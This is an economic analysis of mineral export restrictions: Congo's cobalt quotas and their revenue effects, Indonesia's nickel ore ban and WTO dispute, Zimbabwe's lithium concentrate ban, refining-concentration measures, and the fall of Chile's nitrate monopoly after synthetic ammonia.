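Because of such delays, ARECOMS let companies carry unused quotas forward for several months. Mining Weekly's *Congo withdraws unused cobalt export quotas* (2026) reports that it then set a deadline of 30 June, after which any unused first-half quota would pass to the strategic quota. Companies rushed to ship, and June accounted for almost half of the second quarter's exports, according to Congolese mining statistics reported in Shanghai Metals Market's *DRC Cobalt Exports Surge, Shifting Near-Term Bargaining Power to Buyers* (2026). Most of that cargo would have reached China in August and September, which suggests that the deadline contributed to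 the September price slump.

### Whether Congo earned more

Congo exported 61,441 tonnes of cobalt in the first nine months of 2026, compared with more than 145,000 in the same months of 2024. To earn the same revenue, each tonne had to sell for about 2.4 times the 2024 price.

Hydroxide prices fell by 15% during 2024 and ended that year at $5.90 a pound, so the average was probably about $14,200 a tonne, which puts the break-even price for 2026 at about $33,500. The actual average for January to September was well above that, probably about $52,000. The price stood between $55,000 and $58,000 at the turn of the year. World prices fell by 24% in September to $42,300, so they were still near $56,000 in August, and two-thirds of the exports left before July.

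The table applies the 10% royalty to the cobalt actually exported and assumes a population of 115 million throughout. The last column shows what the 2026 tonnage would have earned at November's price.

| | Jan–Sept 2024 | Jan–Sept 2026 | 2026 tonnage at November's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exports, tonnes | 145,000 | 61,441 | 61,441 |
| Price per tonne | $14,200 | $52,000 | $33,500 |
| Export value | $2.06bn | $3.19bn | $2.06bn |
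| Royalty at 10% | $206m | $319m | $206m |
| Export value per resident | $18 | $28 | $18 |
| Royalty per resident | $1.79 | $2.78 | $1.79 |

By these estimates, Congo exported 58% less cobalt and earned about 55% more from it. Even if the true average price was only $45,000, Congo earned a third more. But by November the price had fallen to the break-even point, where Congo would have earned as much by exporting freely at 2024 prices.

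The choice of price matters. Congo's finance minister told AFP that the policy had raised cobalt from $22,000 a tonne to $54,000 or $55,000. The lower figure looks like the price of refined metal, which sold for much more than hydroxide before the ban. At $55,000, the price would be 2.5 times as high, barely enough to make up for the lost volume. Congo mostly sells hydroxide, so the hydroxide price is the better measure, but companies with long-term contracts may have received less than the market price.

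The restrictions also look worse financially when 2025 is included. Congo exported only about 41,000 tonnes that year, nearly all of it before the ban and at low prices. From January 2025 to September 2026 it sold roughly 102,000 tonnes for about $3.7 billion. At 2024's pace and prices it would have sold 338,000 tonnes for $4.8 billion. Free exports would probably have pushed the price below 2024's level, though, since the market already had a surplus. If the average had dropped to about $11,000 a tonne, some 10% below the February 2025 low, those 338,000 tonnes would have earned no more than the restricted exports did. Mining companies also still hold much of the unsold cobalt.

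The extra royalty in the first nine months of 2026 comes to only about a dollar per Congolese resident. The government also taxes mining profits and owns stakes in some mines, so its total gain should be larger, and royalties paid in advance on unused quotas would add to it. According to Congo Virtuel's *56,000 USD per Ton of Cobalt*, President Félix Tshisekedi's government hoped for $2.3 billion in public revenue from cobalt in 2026, or $20 per resident, compared with $617 million had it not intervened. Even if companies had exported the whole annual quota at $56,000 a tonne, the state would have had to collect 43% of the sales value to reach that target, and the price has since dropped by two-fifths.

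Most of the extra sales revenue goes first to mining companies, and Chinese companies own a majority of the mines that produce 72% of Congo's cobalt. Chinese refiners paid so much for hydroxide that many were losing money by mid-2026. So the policy partly moved money from one group of Chinese companies to another, with Congo taking a share.

### How buyers got around the shortage

Indonesia was the most visible alternative supplier. It produced 42,500 tonnes of cobalt in 2025, up 29% in a year and slightly more than Congo exported. Its refiners extract the cobalt from nickel ore, using hot acid under high pressure to treat a layer that miners used to throw away. Indonesia encouraged companies to build the plants that do this by requiring them to process nickel domestically. A high cobalt price makes the plants more profitable, but they can keep running when it is low because nickel sales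 cover most of their costs. Congo would therefore find it hard to win back market share by flooding the market later.

Indonesia can't soon replace all the cobalt lost to Congo's quotas. S&P Global's analysts forecast Indonesian output of about 67,000 tonnes in 2027, about 28,000 more than they expected for 2025, while Congo's quotas are more than 100,000 tonnes a year below its 2024 production. The Indonesian plants also need large amounts of sulphur, three-quarters of which normally passes through the Strait of Hormuz. The 2026 blockade there has reportedly already forced some producers to lower their output plans.

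Recycling responded faster, with China's monthly output of recycled cobalt salts roughly doubling between June 2025 and June 2026, to between 4,000 and 4,500 tonnes. Recycling's share of China's cobalt raw material rose from 13% in early 2025 to 34% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Shanghai Metals Market. Part of that rise reflects the collapse in imports from Congo, which would have increased the share of any other source, but the extra recycled output still amounts to about 24,000 tonnes a year. Much of this recycled metal presumably came from Congo originally, so Congo's new exports now compete with its past ones, which an export ban cannot restrict.

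Indonesia's forecast growth and China's extra recycling together come to around 52,000 tonnes a year. The world produced 48,000 tonnes more cobalt than it used in 2024, so only part of what Congo holds back needs replacing. If demand stayed at its 2024 level, the two sources could come close to covering the shortage.

Battery makers can also stop using cobalt by switching to lithium iron phosphate (LFP) batteries, which contain no cobalt or nickel. LFP batteries are cheaper and safer than cobalt batteries, and the performance gap has narrowed. Andy Home (2025), in *Congo's attempt to control cobalt market risks becoming supply shock*, reports that Macquarie Bank now expects LFP's share of the vehicle battery market to rise from 48% in 2024 to 65% in 2029, whereas it previously expected the share to level off at about 49%.

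It is hard to say how much of this shift Congo caused. Tesla began cutting the cobalt in its batteries in 2020, and most Chinese electric cars had already moved to LFP before the ban. The average new passenger vehicle contained 2.2 kilograms of cobalt in September 2025, according to Home. At hydroxide prices, that much cobalt cost about $29 at the start of 2025 and $123 at the end. The average includes cars without cobalt, so the increase was larger for cars that use it, but it was still a small part of the car's price. Manufacturers may have worried more about uncertain supply than about cost, since running out of cobalt would stop production of cobalt batteries.

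In October 2025, when the price of cobalt hydroxide had slightly more than tripled, CMOC's chief commercial officer, Kenny Ives, said it was already "at the upper end of what people will tolerate without being forced to switch" (Mining Weekly, *Cobalt rally risks pushing away battery makers, top miner says*, 2025). Ives was not a neutral source, because CMOC had an interest in larger quotas. Cobalt demand grew by 13% in 2025, and battery factories raised the share of cobalt chemistries in their output for electric vehicles to 48%. But in the cars sold that year, the share of cobalt chemistries fell by eight percentage points to 44%. Factories were making cobalt batteries faster than drivers were buying them, and demand for cobalt weakened when orders did in 2026.

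Stockpiles softened the shortage at first and now put downward pressure on the price. China's state planning agency had bought large volumes of cobalt in 2024 while prices were low, and refiners had stocks of their own. Inside Congo, companies have piled up the cobalt they can't export. The country mined roughly 197,000 tonnes in 2025, and about 150,000 tonnes stayed in the country, equal to more than a year and a half of export quotas, though some of it may be half-processed. In April 2026 Congo created a strategic reserve, which ARECOMS manages and may fill by buying companies' surplus, though it hasn't said at what price. Buyers who know about this stock have a reason to wait, because a government short of cash might release it.

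Congo's mines also keep producing cobalt at almost any price because it is a by-product of copper. A typical Congolese mine yields ten tonnes of copper for each tonne of cobalt, and Kisanfu yields only 2.6. With copper prices near record highs, CMOC planned to produce up to 120,000 tonnes of cobalt in 2026, almost four times its quota. Glencore instead cut its cobalt output by 39% in the first quarter, leaving the metal in the ground or dissolved in its processing circuits, while producing 19% more copper.

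Low cobalt prices don't close copper mines, and cobalt's status as a by-product is a large part of why the glut arose. It also gives Congo unusual staying power, because the country could withhold cobalt and keep selling copper. Congo's copper exports reached a record in the first half of 2026, as Mining Weekly's *Congo copper exports hit record levels* reports.

### Price control or lost customers

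Supporters of the policy point out that Congo used to have no say in the price of a metal whose supply it dominated. Semafor's correspondent now compares the country to OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, and cites S&P Global modelling in which the quotas make Congo's cobalt exports worth about 24% more in 2027 than in 2024. The Cobalt Institute also thinks the market has changed fundamentally, because the amount of cobalt reaching buyers now depends on the next decision by the Congolese regulator, ARECOMS, rather than on the mines.

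The 24% estimate is now less certain. If exports for the rest of 2024 kept the pace of the first nine months, Congo would need an average hydroxide price of about $35,000 to reach 24%, assuming it used its full quota. November's price was already slightly below that.

S&P Global's December 2025 market report gives the opposing case that Congo risked eroding its dominance, because high prices would attract rival producers, encourage recycling and speed the move to cobalt-free batteries. The Cobalt Institute expects Indonesia to add more supply than Congo by 2030 and to produce 32% of the world's mined cobalt in 2035, but it still expects Congo to keep more than half of the market until at least 2040. Peter Major, a mining analyst quoted by Semafor, objects that quotas make smuggled cobalt more valuable and restrict large, transparent companies more than those that operate in secret.

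The events of 2026 partly support both cases. Congo showed that it could move the world price and raise its export income, at least for a while. The fall since then has several causes, some of which Congo can correct by avoiding another rush before a deadline and by cutting quotas if demand stays weak. But it can't undo investment in recycling plants or persuade a carmaker to redesign a battery that already works without cobalt.

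Under the bargaining test, the cost of switching to substitutes seems to have set the price ceiling so far. Chinese mining companies have put growing pressure on the president's office, according to Africa Intelligence's *Kinshasa on verge of winning its bet on the cobalt market* (2026), and the United States has sought better access through a minerals partnership signed in December 2025, but Congo still announced a second ban.

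Congo's leverage was greatest in the 14 months between the first ban and the April peak, while buyers were using up their stocks and had not yet found enough cobalt elsewhere. As the second ban starts, recycling plants are already running at a higher rate and more Indonesian capacity is on the way. At November's price, each month without exports delays up to $243 million in base-quota sales and $24 million in royalties. If the price doesn't recover by the four-month review, Congo will have postponed nearly $1 billion in sales and added about 29,000 tonnes to the stockpile that buyers are already waiting for it to release.

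## Raw-ore export bans in Indonesia and Zimbabwe

Indonesia banned exports of raw nickel ore and Zimbabwe banned exports of raw lithium ore, so that anyone who wanted the minerals had to process them in the country first. Congo, by contrast, limited how much cobalt could be exported.

An export ban works partly by making ore cheaper at home. Suppose miners can sell a tonne of ore abroad for $50. Once the government bans exports, local smelters are the only customers, and they might pay $30. If smelting that tonne costs $15 more in the host country than in China, the $20 discount, in effect a subsidy from the mine owners, still makes a local smelter worth building. The policy fails if the mines can't survive on the lower price, or if processing costs far more locally than abroad.

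### Indonesia's nickel smelters

Indonesia has the world's largest nickel reserves. It banned exports of raw nickel ore in 2014, relaxed the ban in 2017 for low-grade ore from companies that were building smelters, and banned all nickel ore exports in January 2020. By 2023 its plants could make eight million tonnes of nickel products a year, according to C4ADS (2025), a research group in Washington. (Much of that weight is iron, because most of the plants make nickel alloys for stainless steel.)

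In August 2023 President Joko Widodo said that nickel exports had grown from 17 trillion rupiah a year to 510 trillion, or about $34 billion. That is a gross figure, which includes the cost of imported inputs and the profits that foreign owners take home. The Indonesian economist Faisal Basri estimated that Indonesia kept at most a tenth of the value added by processing, since most of the plants were Chinese and had long tax holidays.

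The first layer of company records doesn't clearly show who owns Indonesia's refineries. C4ADS traced ownership to the second layer and found that Chinese shareholders held 61% of refining capacity and Indonesians 13%. Further tracing raised the Chinese share above 75%. Two Chinese groups, Tsingshan and Jiangsu Delong, had stakes in refineries that make up over 70% of the country's capacity.

If Indonesians receive 13% of the profits, $13 of every $100 in profit stays in Indonesia under a full tax holiday, compared with about $32 at the normal corporate tax rate of 22%. The government also collects royalties on the ore, and local companies sell the plants coal and services, so the country's total gain is larger than its share of the profits.

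### The EU's case at the World Trade Organization

The European Union, which has a stainless steel industry, challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2019. A WTO panel ruled in November 2022 that the export ban and the requirement to process nickel ore in Indonesia broke Article XI:1 of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which prohibits most export restrictions other than taxes. The panel also rejected Indonesia's defence under an exception for temporary measures against critical shortages, according to a European Commission statement in 1848.nl's *WTO panel rules against Indonesia's export limitations on raw materials*.

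Indonesia had told the panel that the earlier growth in ore exports came from "predatory" foreign mining, which used up its reserves and damaged the environment. *Risky Futures* (2024) describes this as a claim to absolute economic sovereignty. But a state that owns its ore outright may still have promised in a treaty not to block ore exports.

The ruling has had little effect. World Trade Scanner's *Indonesia Appeals Panel Report on Nickel Ore Case* reports that Indonesia appealed in December 2022, when the WTO had no appeals judges to hear the case because its members could not agree on filling the vacancies. Such an appeal, which trade lawyers call "appealing into the void", leaves a panel's ruling unenforceable. In November 2025 Indonesia turned down an EU proposal to get around this, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia rebuffs EU WTO dispute workaround amid appellate void* (2025).

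Under the bargaining test, the EU's easiest means of coercion stopped working. It could still retaliate with trade barriers, but those would also hurt European importers. Other poor states can rely on the same delay only while the WTO has no appeals judges.

### Output quotas in 2026

Chinese companies have invested more than $65 billion in Indonesian smelters, industrial estates and battery-material plants over the past decade, according to *Indonesia's nickel rule changes are spooking Chinese investors* (Negara and Suryadinata, 2026). Negara and Suryadinata attribute the success of Indonesia's raw-ore export ban mainly to these companies' willingness to take risks, helped by cheap coal power and weak environmental enforcement.

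Once the smelters were built, Indonesia's government proposed higher royalties, tightened the rules on keeping export earnings in the country and cut the quotas on how much ore miners may dig. Investors complained to President Prabowo Subianto in a formal letter. This is the obsolescing bargain that Vernon described, and so far its results have been mixed. Karyza (2026) reports in *Govt scraps mining profit-sharing plan, relaxes coal and nickel quotas* that in June the government dropped a plan to take a share of mining profits and relaxed the quotas.

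A company cannot move a finished smelter, but it can build the next one elsewhere. Tsingshan is considering a major development in Madagascar, and Lygend, another Chinese nickel company, is looking at Tanzania and New Caledonia, according to Duan, Suroyo and Burton (2026), in *Chinese investors behind Indonesia's nickel boom scout alternatives as policy changes bite*.

The quotas were also meant to raise the price of nickel, which fell by 47% between January 2023 and July 2024 as Indonesian output surged. The government allowed miners 379 million tonnes of ore in 2025 and planned only 250 to 260 million for 2026. Indonesia produces over 60% of the world's nickel, yet Mining Weekly's *Indonesia's nickel production curbs leave market unconvinced* (2026) reports that the country is struggling to use this share to control prices. On 2 October nickel fell to $15,510 a tonne, its lowest price of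 the year to that point (Juwita, *Indonesia mulls nickel smelter moratorium as global supply swells*, 2026).

Congo had more success with cobalt, probably because its restrictions mostly hurt refiners in China. Indonesia's smelters are in Indonesia, so an ore shortage shuts them down first. They were already at risk of running short by June, according to Mulyana's *Pemerintah Belum Buka Relaksasi RKAB Nikel* (2026). In August the miners' association said the government would grant extra quotas only to smelters that were low on ore (Mining Weekly, *Indonesian nickel miner group says 2026 production quota additions to be granted*, 2026). By October the government had raised the 2026 total to about 290 million tonnes, according to Eastmoney's *印尼政府已批准修订后的2026年RKAB镍矿生产配额约为2.9亿吨* (2026). If smelters can get more ore whenever they run short, the quotas stop working just as they begin to reduce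 the supply of metal.

The energy minister, Bahlil Lahadalia, put the global oversupply at about 2.5 million tonnes in October and suggested a moratorium on new plants that make semi-finished nickel, according to Antara News' *Indonesia considers moratorium on new nickel smelters amid oversupply* (2026). The government spent years pushing companies to build smelters and may now have to stop them from building more. It plans to cut the ore quota to 225–250 million tonnes in 2027, according to Shangbao Indonesia's *印尼拟将2027年镍矿石产量配额 降至2.25亿—2.5亿吨* (2026).

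### Zimbabwe's lithium

Zimbabwe, Africa's largest lithium producer, banned exports of raw lithium ore in December 2022. Miners could still crush the ore and separate out a concentrate, typically about 6% lithium oxide, which they shipped abroad. The government now wants them to turn the concentrate into lithium sulphate, which refiners make into battery chemicals.

On 25 February 2026 Zimbabwe suspended exports of all raw minerals and lithium concentrate, citing malpractice in the trade. In April it set conditions for resuming exports. Lithium producers had to commit in writing to a timetable for building sulphate plants, and concentrate carries a 10% export tax until a full ban takes effect on 1 January 2027. These details come from The Zimbabwean's *Zimbabwe lithium concentrate ban takes effect in January* (2026).

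Only one plant was complete by August, a $400 million facility that the Chinese company Huayou Cobalt built at its Arcadia mine and had running by July. Two more Chinese-owned plants, at Bikita and Kamativi, were still under construction. In June the finance minister, Mthuli Ncube, rejected pleas for more time and told companies without a plant to pay Huayou or Bikita to process their concentrate, according to Xinhua's *Zimbabwe insists on 2027 lithium concentrates export ban deadline despite extension plea* (2026). If the deadline holds and no other plant is ready, Huayou's competitors will have nowhere else to take their lithium, and Huayou could take much of their profit.

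The planned plants are also too small for the country's output. The Zimbabwean's *Zimbabwe tweaks lithium export tax rule, mandates local sourcing by miners* (2026) reports an industry forecast of 2.3 million tonnes of concentrate and 208,000 tonnes of sulphate in 2027. At the government's assumed ratio of five tonnes of concentrate to one tonne of sulphate, making that much sulphate would use about 1.04 million tonnes of concentrate, or 45%, and leave 1.26 million tonnes with no legal buyer.

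Concentrate is Zimbabwe's main lithium export, bringing in $1.812 billion from January to September 2026, compared with $191 million for sulphate, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *Zimbabwe's lithium landscape*. At that rate, a strict ban could hold up more than $1 billion of sales a year. Ncube did not say in his November budget speech whether the ban would start on time. Postponing it would give companies a reason to build plants slowly, but if the government enforces it in January, the country will lose much of its export income until more plants open.

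Ncube did announce a change to the export tax. Zimbabwe will now tax concentrate on the value of the sulphate it could have become, while sulphate stays untaxed. A tonne of concentrate counts as a fifth of a tonne of sulphate, so if concentrate sells for $1,100 a tonne and sulphate for $8,000, the taxable value rises from $1,100 to $1,600. If the rate stays at 10%, the tax rises from $110 to $160. Like a ban, the tax would encourage exporters to process their lithium, though less strongly, and the state would earn money from those who didn't. WTO rules are also generally more lenient towards export taxes than bans.

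A 10% tax on all concentrate sold in those nine months would have raised about $181 million, or roughly $11 per resident. Huayou's local subsidiary says it has paid over $100 million in taxes since it started operating, and is asking for relief because it can't deduct export taxes from its taxable profit (Taruvinga 2026, *Prospect Lithium says it has paid over US$100m in taxes*).

### Owning ore and controlling refining

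The case for these bans assumes that a country gains power by processing its ore as well as mining it. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, tested part of this idea by measuring how concentrated each stage of the AI supply chain is. The measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI):

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

where each s is one supplier's share of the market. Four equal suppliers give an index of 2,500, and a single supplier gives 10,000. US regulators treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. For minerals, Akimitsu used the shares of countries instead of companies.

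| Mineral | Reserves | Mining | Refining or processing | China's share of the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 745 | 1,206 | 2,584 | 48% |
| Graphite | 1,833 | 6,114 | 8,649 | 93% |
| Rare earths | 3,394 | 5,054 | 8,100 | 90% |
| Cobalt | 2,815 | 5,562 | 6,241 | 79% |
| Gallium | none reported | n/a | 9,804 | 99% |

By comparison, the market for using AI models scores about 1,150 when measured by company. Gallium has no reserves figure because it has no deposits of its own. Producers recover it while refining alumina, the raw material for aluminium.

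For every mineral with reported reserves, the reserves are less concentrated than mining or refining, and refining is the most concentrated. China dominates cobalt refining but has only 1.3% of the world's cobalt reserves. Brazil has about a quarter of rare-earth reserves but produces almost no rare earths. Akimitsu concludes that refining is concentrated because of where companies built plants, and that governments could change this. Nickel and lithium are not among the minerals measured. Reserves include only what is worth extracting at current prices, so a price rise can give more countries reserves.

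Building a rival refinery is difficult, though, because a new plant needs a guaranteed supply of ore and guaranteed customers, while an established refiner has years more experience and can undercut it. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies appeared. An export ban secures only the ore, but Indonesia avoided the other problems because the established Chinese companies built the plants there themselves.

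Akimitsu also finds that the danger for computing hardware is losing the supply of a mineral, and that a higher price matters little. If a mineral makes up 0.1% of the cost of a chip, doubling the mineral's price raises the cost of the chip by about 0.1%. But if the mineral stops arriving, the factory can't make the chip at all.

A state with ore but no refinery has strong leverage only if its ore is hard to replace, as Congo's cobalt is in the short run. A chipmaker would pay almost anything to avoid stopping production, but it buys from a refiner. Suppose a factory would lose 1,000 without a mineral, and the refiner pays 4 for the ore but could buy similar ore from another country for 5. If the first country stops selling, the refiner loses only 1. If the refiner stops selling and no other refinery exists, the factory loses the full 1,000.

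The finding about cost fits nickel less well. A tonne of ordinary stainless steel contains about 80 kilograms of nickel, worth about $1,240 at October's price. That is a large part of the steel's production cost, so steelmakers have good reason to look for alternatives when nickel becomes expensive.

The index may also overstate how much control a government gains from a domestic refinery. Indonesia can stop a Chinese-owned smelter by cutting off its ore or blocking its exports, but it would find it much harder to keep the smelter running without the owner's engineers, spare parts and customers. Many of the plants also make only intermediate products, so buyers abroad may keep control of the last step. Semi-finished nickel makes up 50 to 60% of Indonesia's output, and lithium sulphate needs further refining.

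### What an automated plant would leave behind

Jobs have been one of the main attractions of this strategy. The Morowali industrial park, on the island of Sulawesi, employs more than 80,000 people. Assuming an average wage of $5,000 a year, they earn about $400 million a year in total. If machines replaced all these workers, Indonesia could raise the same amount with an export tax of about 1.2% on the $34 billion of nickel exports that Widodo cited.

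A government could in principle replace the lost wages at one park with a fairly small tax, but it would have to collect the money and then pass it on to people who no longer worked there. A tax holiday makes little sense for a plant like this, because the host country gives up the tax and gets few jobs in return.

The other usual benefits would shrink too. Zimbabwe will require mining companies and other large businesses to buy at least 15% of their inputs from local manufacturers. If those manufacturers also run on machines and software licensed from abroad, much of the money will leave the country. Local workers would no longer learn the trade by doing it, and that learning is one of the traditional arguments for protecting a new industry. But fewer people would get hurt. More than 90 workers died in Indonesian nickel plants between 2015 and 2023, according to figures C4ADS cites. The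 pollution would remain unless the plants changed how they generate power and dispose of waste.

Apart from tax, the host would mainly gain bargaining power from the company's sunk investment, such as Huayou's $400 million at Arcadia. Automation could reduce this advantage too. If robots could build the same plant for $100 million, Huayou would lose much less by leaving. AI could also supply the experience that new refiners lack. Refining would then be less of a bottleneck, because many more countries could process minerals, and a government that had just acquired a refinery would have neighbours that could easily get one too.

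Foreign owners might also run automated plants remotely. If a government seized a plant in a dispute, the software might stop working.

### Indonesia's dependence on imported sulphur

Processing also requires inputs that a country may not have. The Indonesian plants whose cobalt competes with Congo's also make battery-grade nickel, and they depend on imported sulphur to make sulphuric acid. Indonesia imported 725,900 tonnes of sulphur in July 2026, two-thirds of it from five Gulf countries, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *Indonesia's Sulphur and Sulphuric Acid Import and Export Data for July* (2026). Three ports that serve nickel plants received 90% of these imports.

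In June Iran declared the Strait of Hormuz, the usual route for Gulf sulphur, closed to all vessels, as Xinhua's *Indonesia turns to African oil to blunt impact of Hormuz Strait tensions* (2026) reports. A week later tensions were easing and there were plans to reopen the strait. Indonesia's sulphur imports then more than doubled in July, perhaps because delayed cargoes arrived, and fell by 62% in August. Supplies from the United Arab Emirates dropped from 256,800 tonnes to 31,600, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *Indonesia's Sulphur and Sulphuric Acid Import and Export Data for August* (2026).

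The August figure makes the shortage look worse than it was. Sulphur imports for July and August together were about 44% higher than in the same months of 2025, so plants that had stored July's sulphur could have kept working. Some also bought sulphuric acid directly. Indonesia imported 72,600 tonnes in August from India and South Korea, which replaces roughly 24,000 tonnes of sulphur. Still, CRU Group's *Nickel HPAL cost curve hit by war and weather* (2026) lists the limits on sulphur imports among the pressures on these plants' costs.

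When Indonesia exported raw ore, a blockade in the Gulf would have mostly affected its customers. Now the Gulf's sulphur producers, or any navy that can close the strait, could slow one of Indonesia's largest industries. Indonesia can reduce the risk by storing more sulphur and buying more from Canada, which supplied a quarter of its sulphur imports in July. Zimbabwe may face a similar problem, because making lithium sulphate from concentrate usually takes sulphuric acid too.

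## Chilean nitrate and the invention that replaced it

Sodium nitrate, or saltpetre, is a mineral rich in nitrogen, which farmers need for fertiliser and armies need for explosives. In the 1890s Chile supplied almost four-fifths of the nitrogen the world used. By the 1960s its nitrate made up 1 or 2% of the world's nitrogen fertiliser. Chile's share fell because chemists had learned to get nitrogen from the air. No other country had seized the deposits, and plenty of nitrate was still in the ground.

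### How Chile got its near-monopoly

Only Latin America and India had natural nitrate worth mining, and India's exports were tiny. The Latin American deposits were in the Atacama Desert, in Tarapacá, which then belonged to Peru, and along what was then Bolivia's coast. According to 1914-1918-online's *Nitrate Production in Latin America*, Peru and Bolivia's attempts to control the British and Chilean companies mining there led to the War of the Pacific (1879–1883). The Bolivian tax at the centre of the dispute was only about 3% of the price of nitrate. Chile won the war and annexed both regions.

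The conquest also left Chile with no neighbour selling the same mineral at a lower tax. Chile charged a fixed duty on every 100 kilograms exported, whatever the price. Between 1906 and 1910, nitrate made up 76% of Chile's exports and export taxes supplied 58% of state revenue, according to Marc Badia-Miró and José Díaz-Bahamonde's chapter in Kuntz Ficker's *La primera era exportadora reconsiderada* (2019).

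### Why Germany made its own

Germany was the largest customer, taking 38% of Chile's nitrate exports in 1912, and worried about British control of the supply. The British chemist William Crookes was warning of a food crisis. In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber and a colleague made ammonia, a compound of nitrogen and hydrogen, in the laboratory. Carl Bosch, at the dye company BASF, scaled up the process, which went into industrial use in 1913, according to Distillations' *Dirty Business*.

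Nitrogen makes up nearly four-fifths of the air, but its atoms come in pairs that are very hard to separate, so most plants can't use it. The Haber-Bosch process forces nitrogen and hydrogen together at high pressure and temperature over a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up:

N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃

Factories can turn the ammonia into fertiliser. Another German method, developed by Wilhelm Ostwald, converts it into nitric acid, the main ingredient of most explosives.

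The First World War made the new process essential. A British blockade stopped Germany's imports of Chilean nitrate from 1915. Some historians think that without synthetic nitrogen Germany would have run out of munitions and lost the war that year.

### Synthetic nitrogen, the war and the Depression

The table combines several sets of statistics, so small differences between years mean little. Most of the market shares come from *El fin del ciclo de expansión del salitre en Chile* (González Miranda, Calderón Gajardo and Artaza Barrios, 2016). The 1928 share is calculated from world output figures in the Southland Times (1929).

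| Year | Chile's share of world nitrogen supply | Nitrate production, million tonnes | Nitrate's share of state revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1894 | 73% | – | – |
| 1906–10 | – | – | 58% |
| 1913 | 55% | 2.77 | – |
| 1915 | – | 1.75 | – |
| 1917 | – | – | just over 50% |
| 1918 | 40% | – | – |
| 1920 | – | – | 50% |
| 1922 | 24% | – | around 30% on average, 1921–29 |
| 1925 | – | 2.52 | – |
| 1927 | – | 1.61 | – |
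| 1928 | 24% | 3.16 | – |
| 1929 | – | 3.24 | – |
| 1933 | – | 0.42 | duty no longer charged |

Chile had lost a quarter of its market share by 1913, when the first Haber-Bosch plant was only starting up. Chilean nitrate's main competitor then was ammonium sulphate, a by-product of making coke and gas from coal. As with Congo's cobalt, producers kept supplying it even when its own price was low.

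The war first reduced Chile's nitrate exports and then increased them. Exports fell by a third in 1914, from about 2.7 million tonnes in 1913, partly because a German fleet was stopping shipments off the Chilean coast. After the British navy sank that fleet, demand for explosives raised exports to almost 3 million tonnes in 1916. The share of Chile's nitrate used for explosives rose from a fifth before the war to almost four-fifths during it. Most of those orders stopped when the fighting ended, and exports in 1919 were 69% lower than in 1918.

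In the 1920s synthetic nitrogen held down the price of Chilean nitrate and took most of the market's growth. The price at the port peaked at $86.50 a tonne in 1920 and never rose above $50 after 1921. World nitrogen output grew by 34% in 1928. That year Chile supplied 390,300 tons of nitrogen, about as much as came from coal by-products, while synthetic ammonia and its products supplied about 577,500 tons. Yet Chile mined more nitrate in 1928 and 1929 than it had in 1913.

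The Depression then caused sales volumes to collapse. Exports fell by 92% between 1929 and 1932. Competition from synthetic fertiliser can't by itself explain such a sudden drop, but it probably explains why Chile didn't win its customers back when farmers could afford fertiliser again.

Historians disagree about which of these events ended the nitrate age. Rodríguez-Morales (2026), in *From Boom to Bust*, describes an abrupt shock from outside: German synthetic nitrate reached the market in 1928, and world demand collapsed in 1931. González Miranda and colleagues put the turning point in 1919 and argue that the war had hidden a decline already visible in 1913. Chile's falling market share supports the earlier date, but the tonnage supports the later one, which may be why many Chileans at the time expected each slump to pass.

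### Whether taxes and cartels hastened the replacement

Abreu and Fernandes, in *Market Power and Commodity Prices*, give the rule for a country that can influence the world price of its export. The tax that earns the country most, as a share of the world price, is

t = 1/η

where η is the percentage by which foreigners cut their purchases from that country when the price rises by 1%. It depends on the country's market share, s:

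η = [E + (1 − s) × R] / s

E measures how strongly the world's total purchases respond to the price, and R measures how strongly rival producers respond. If E is 1 and R is 2, the best tax is 47% of the price at Chile's 1894 share of 73%, and just under 10% at its 1922 share of 24%.

Chile's tax, by contrast, took a larger share of the price as the price fell, because the duty was a fixed amount per tonne. A duty of $12 a tonne, for example, would take 14% of the 1920 peak price and 30% of a price of $40. Mining costs were rising too. Alejandro Bertrand, a Chilean nitrate expert, pointed out in 1919 that the government had set the duty when the ore contained about 50% nitrate, and that the ore now contained less than 17%. In 1922 the head of the producers' association compared the industry to a hen that would die unless the state asked less of it.

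Lüders and Wagner's *Export Tariff, Welfare and Public Finance* suggests why the government was slow to respond. A treasury that gets much of its income from one tax may resist changing it even as the country's monopoly weakens, because it would lose revenue immediately and benefit only later.

Abreu and Fernandes find that exporters with this kind of market power passed higher domestic costs on to foreign buyers. A tax that buyers pay also makes it more profitable to build a competing plant.

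Cartels had less effect, largely because they couldn't hold together. Producers made at least five attempts to coordinate output from 1884 onwards, and Badia-Miró and Díaz-Bahamonde judge that these had little influence on world prices. In August 1913 companies with about two-thirds of production voted to cut output by 10% for six months. Companies outside the agreement expanded, new plants opened, and the cut failed.

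González Miranda and colleagues also blame old technology. Most companies kept using the Shanks process, which suited rich ore and needed many workers. American investors introduced the Guggenheim process only between 1926 and 1930, when the synthetic plants were already running. It extracted four times as much ore per worker and saved at least half the fuel.

Chile's high taxes on nitrate probably did more to spread synthetic nitrogen in the 1920s than to bring about its invention. Germany wanted a secure supply, and even untaxed nitrate could not have passed the British blockade. A lower duty might have persuaded some other countries to keep buying from Chile after the war, although their governments had also seen that a blockade could cut off imports.

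The newspaper report *Great Nitrate Agreement* describes how, by 1929, Chilean producers were making a price agreement with their German and British competitors. Chile then replaced the duty with a national nitrate company, which went bankrupt and closed in 1933. From 1934 a state agency bought nitrate at cost and sold it abroad, and a quarter of the profit went to the treasury.

The loss affected Chile's provinces unevenly. Rodríguez-Morales compares them with estimates of how they would have developed without the collapse. In Santiago and Valparaíso, where the nitrate companies had their offices and banks, industrial production, wages and assets rose to more than double the estimated level. Industry in the mining provinces stagnated. Santiago and Valparaíso recovered by moving managers, technicians, business contacts and money into manufacturing, helped by a shortage of imports. If people's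 labor no longer earned anything, a state would have only the money to move into new industries.

### How a high price pays for the research that removes it

Suppose a country mines a mineral for $40 a tonne and sells a million tonnes a year. A synthetic version would also cost $40 a tonne to make, but by the time the first plants opened, the buyers would have spent $200 million on research and construction, including interest. At an interest rate of 10%, they must save $20 million a year, or $20 a tonne, to justify the investment. They will fund the research only if they expect to pay more than $60 a tonne for the mineral.

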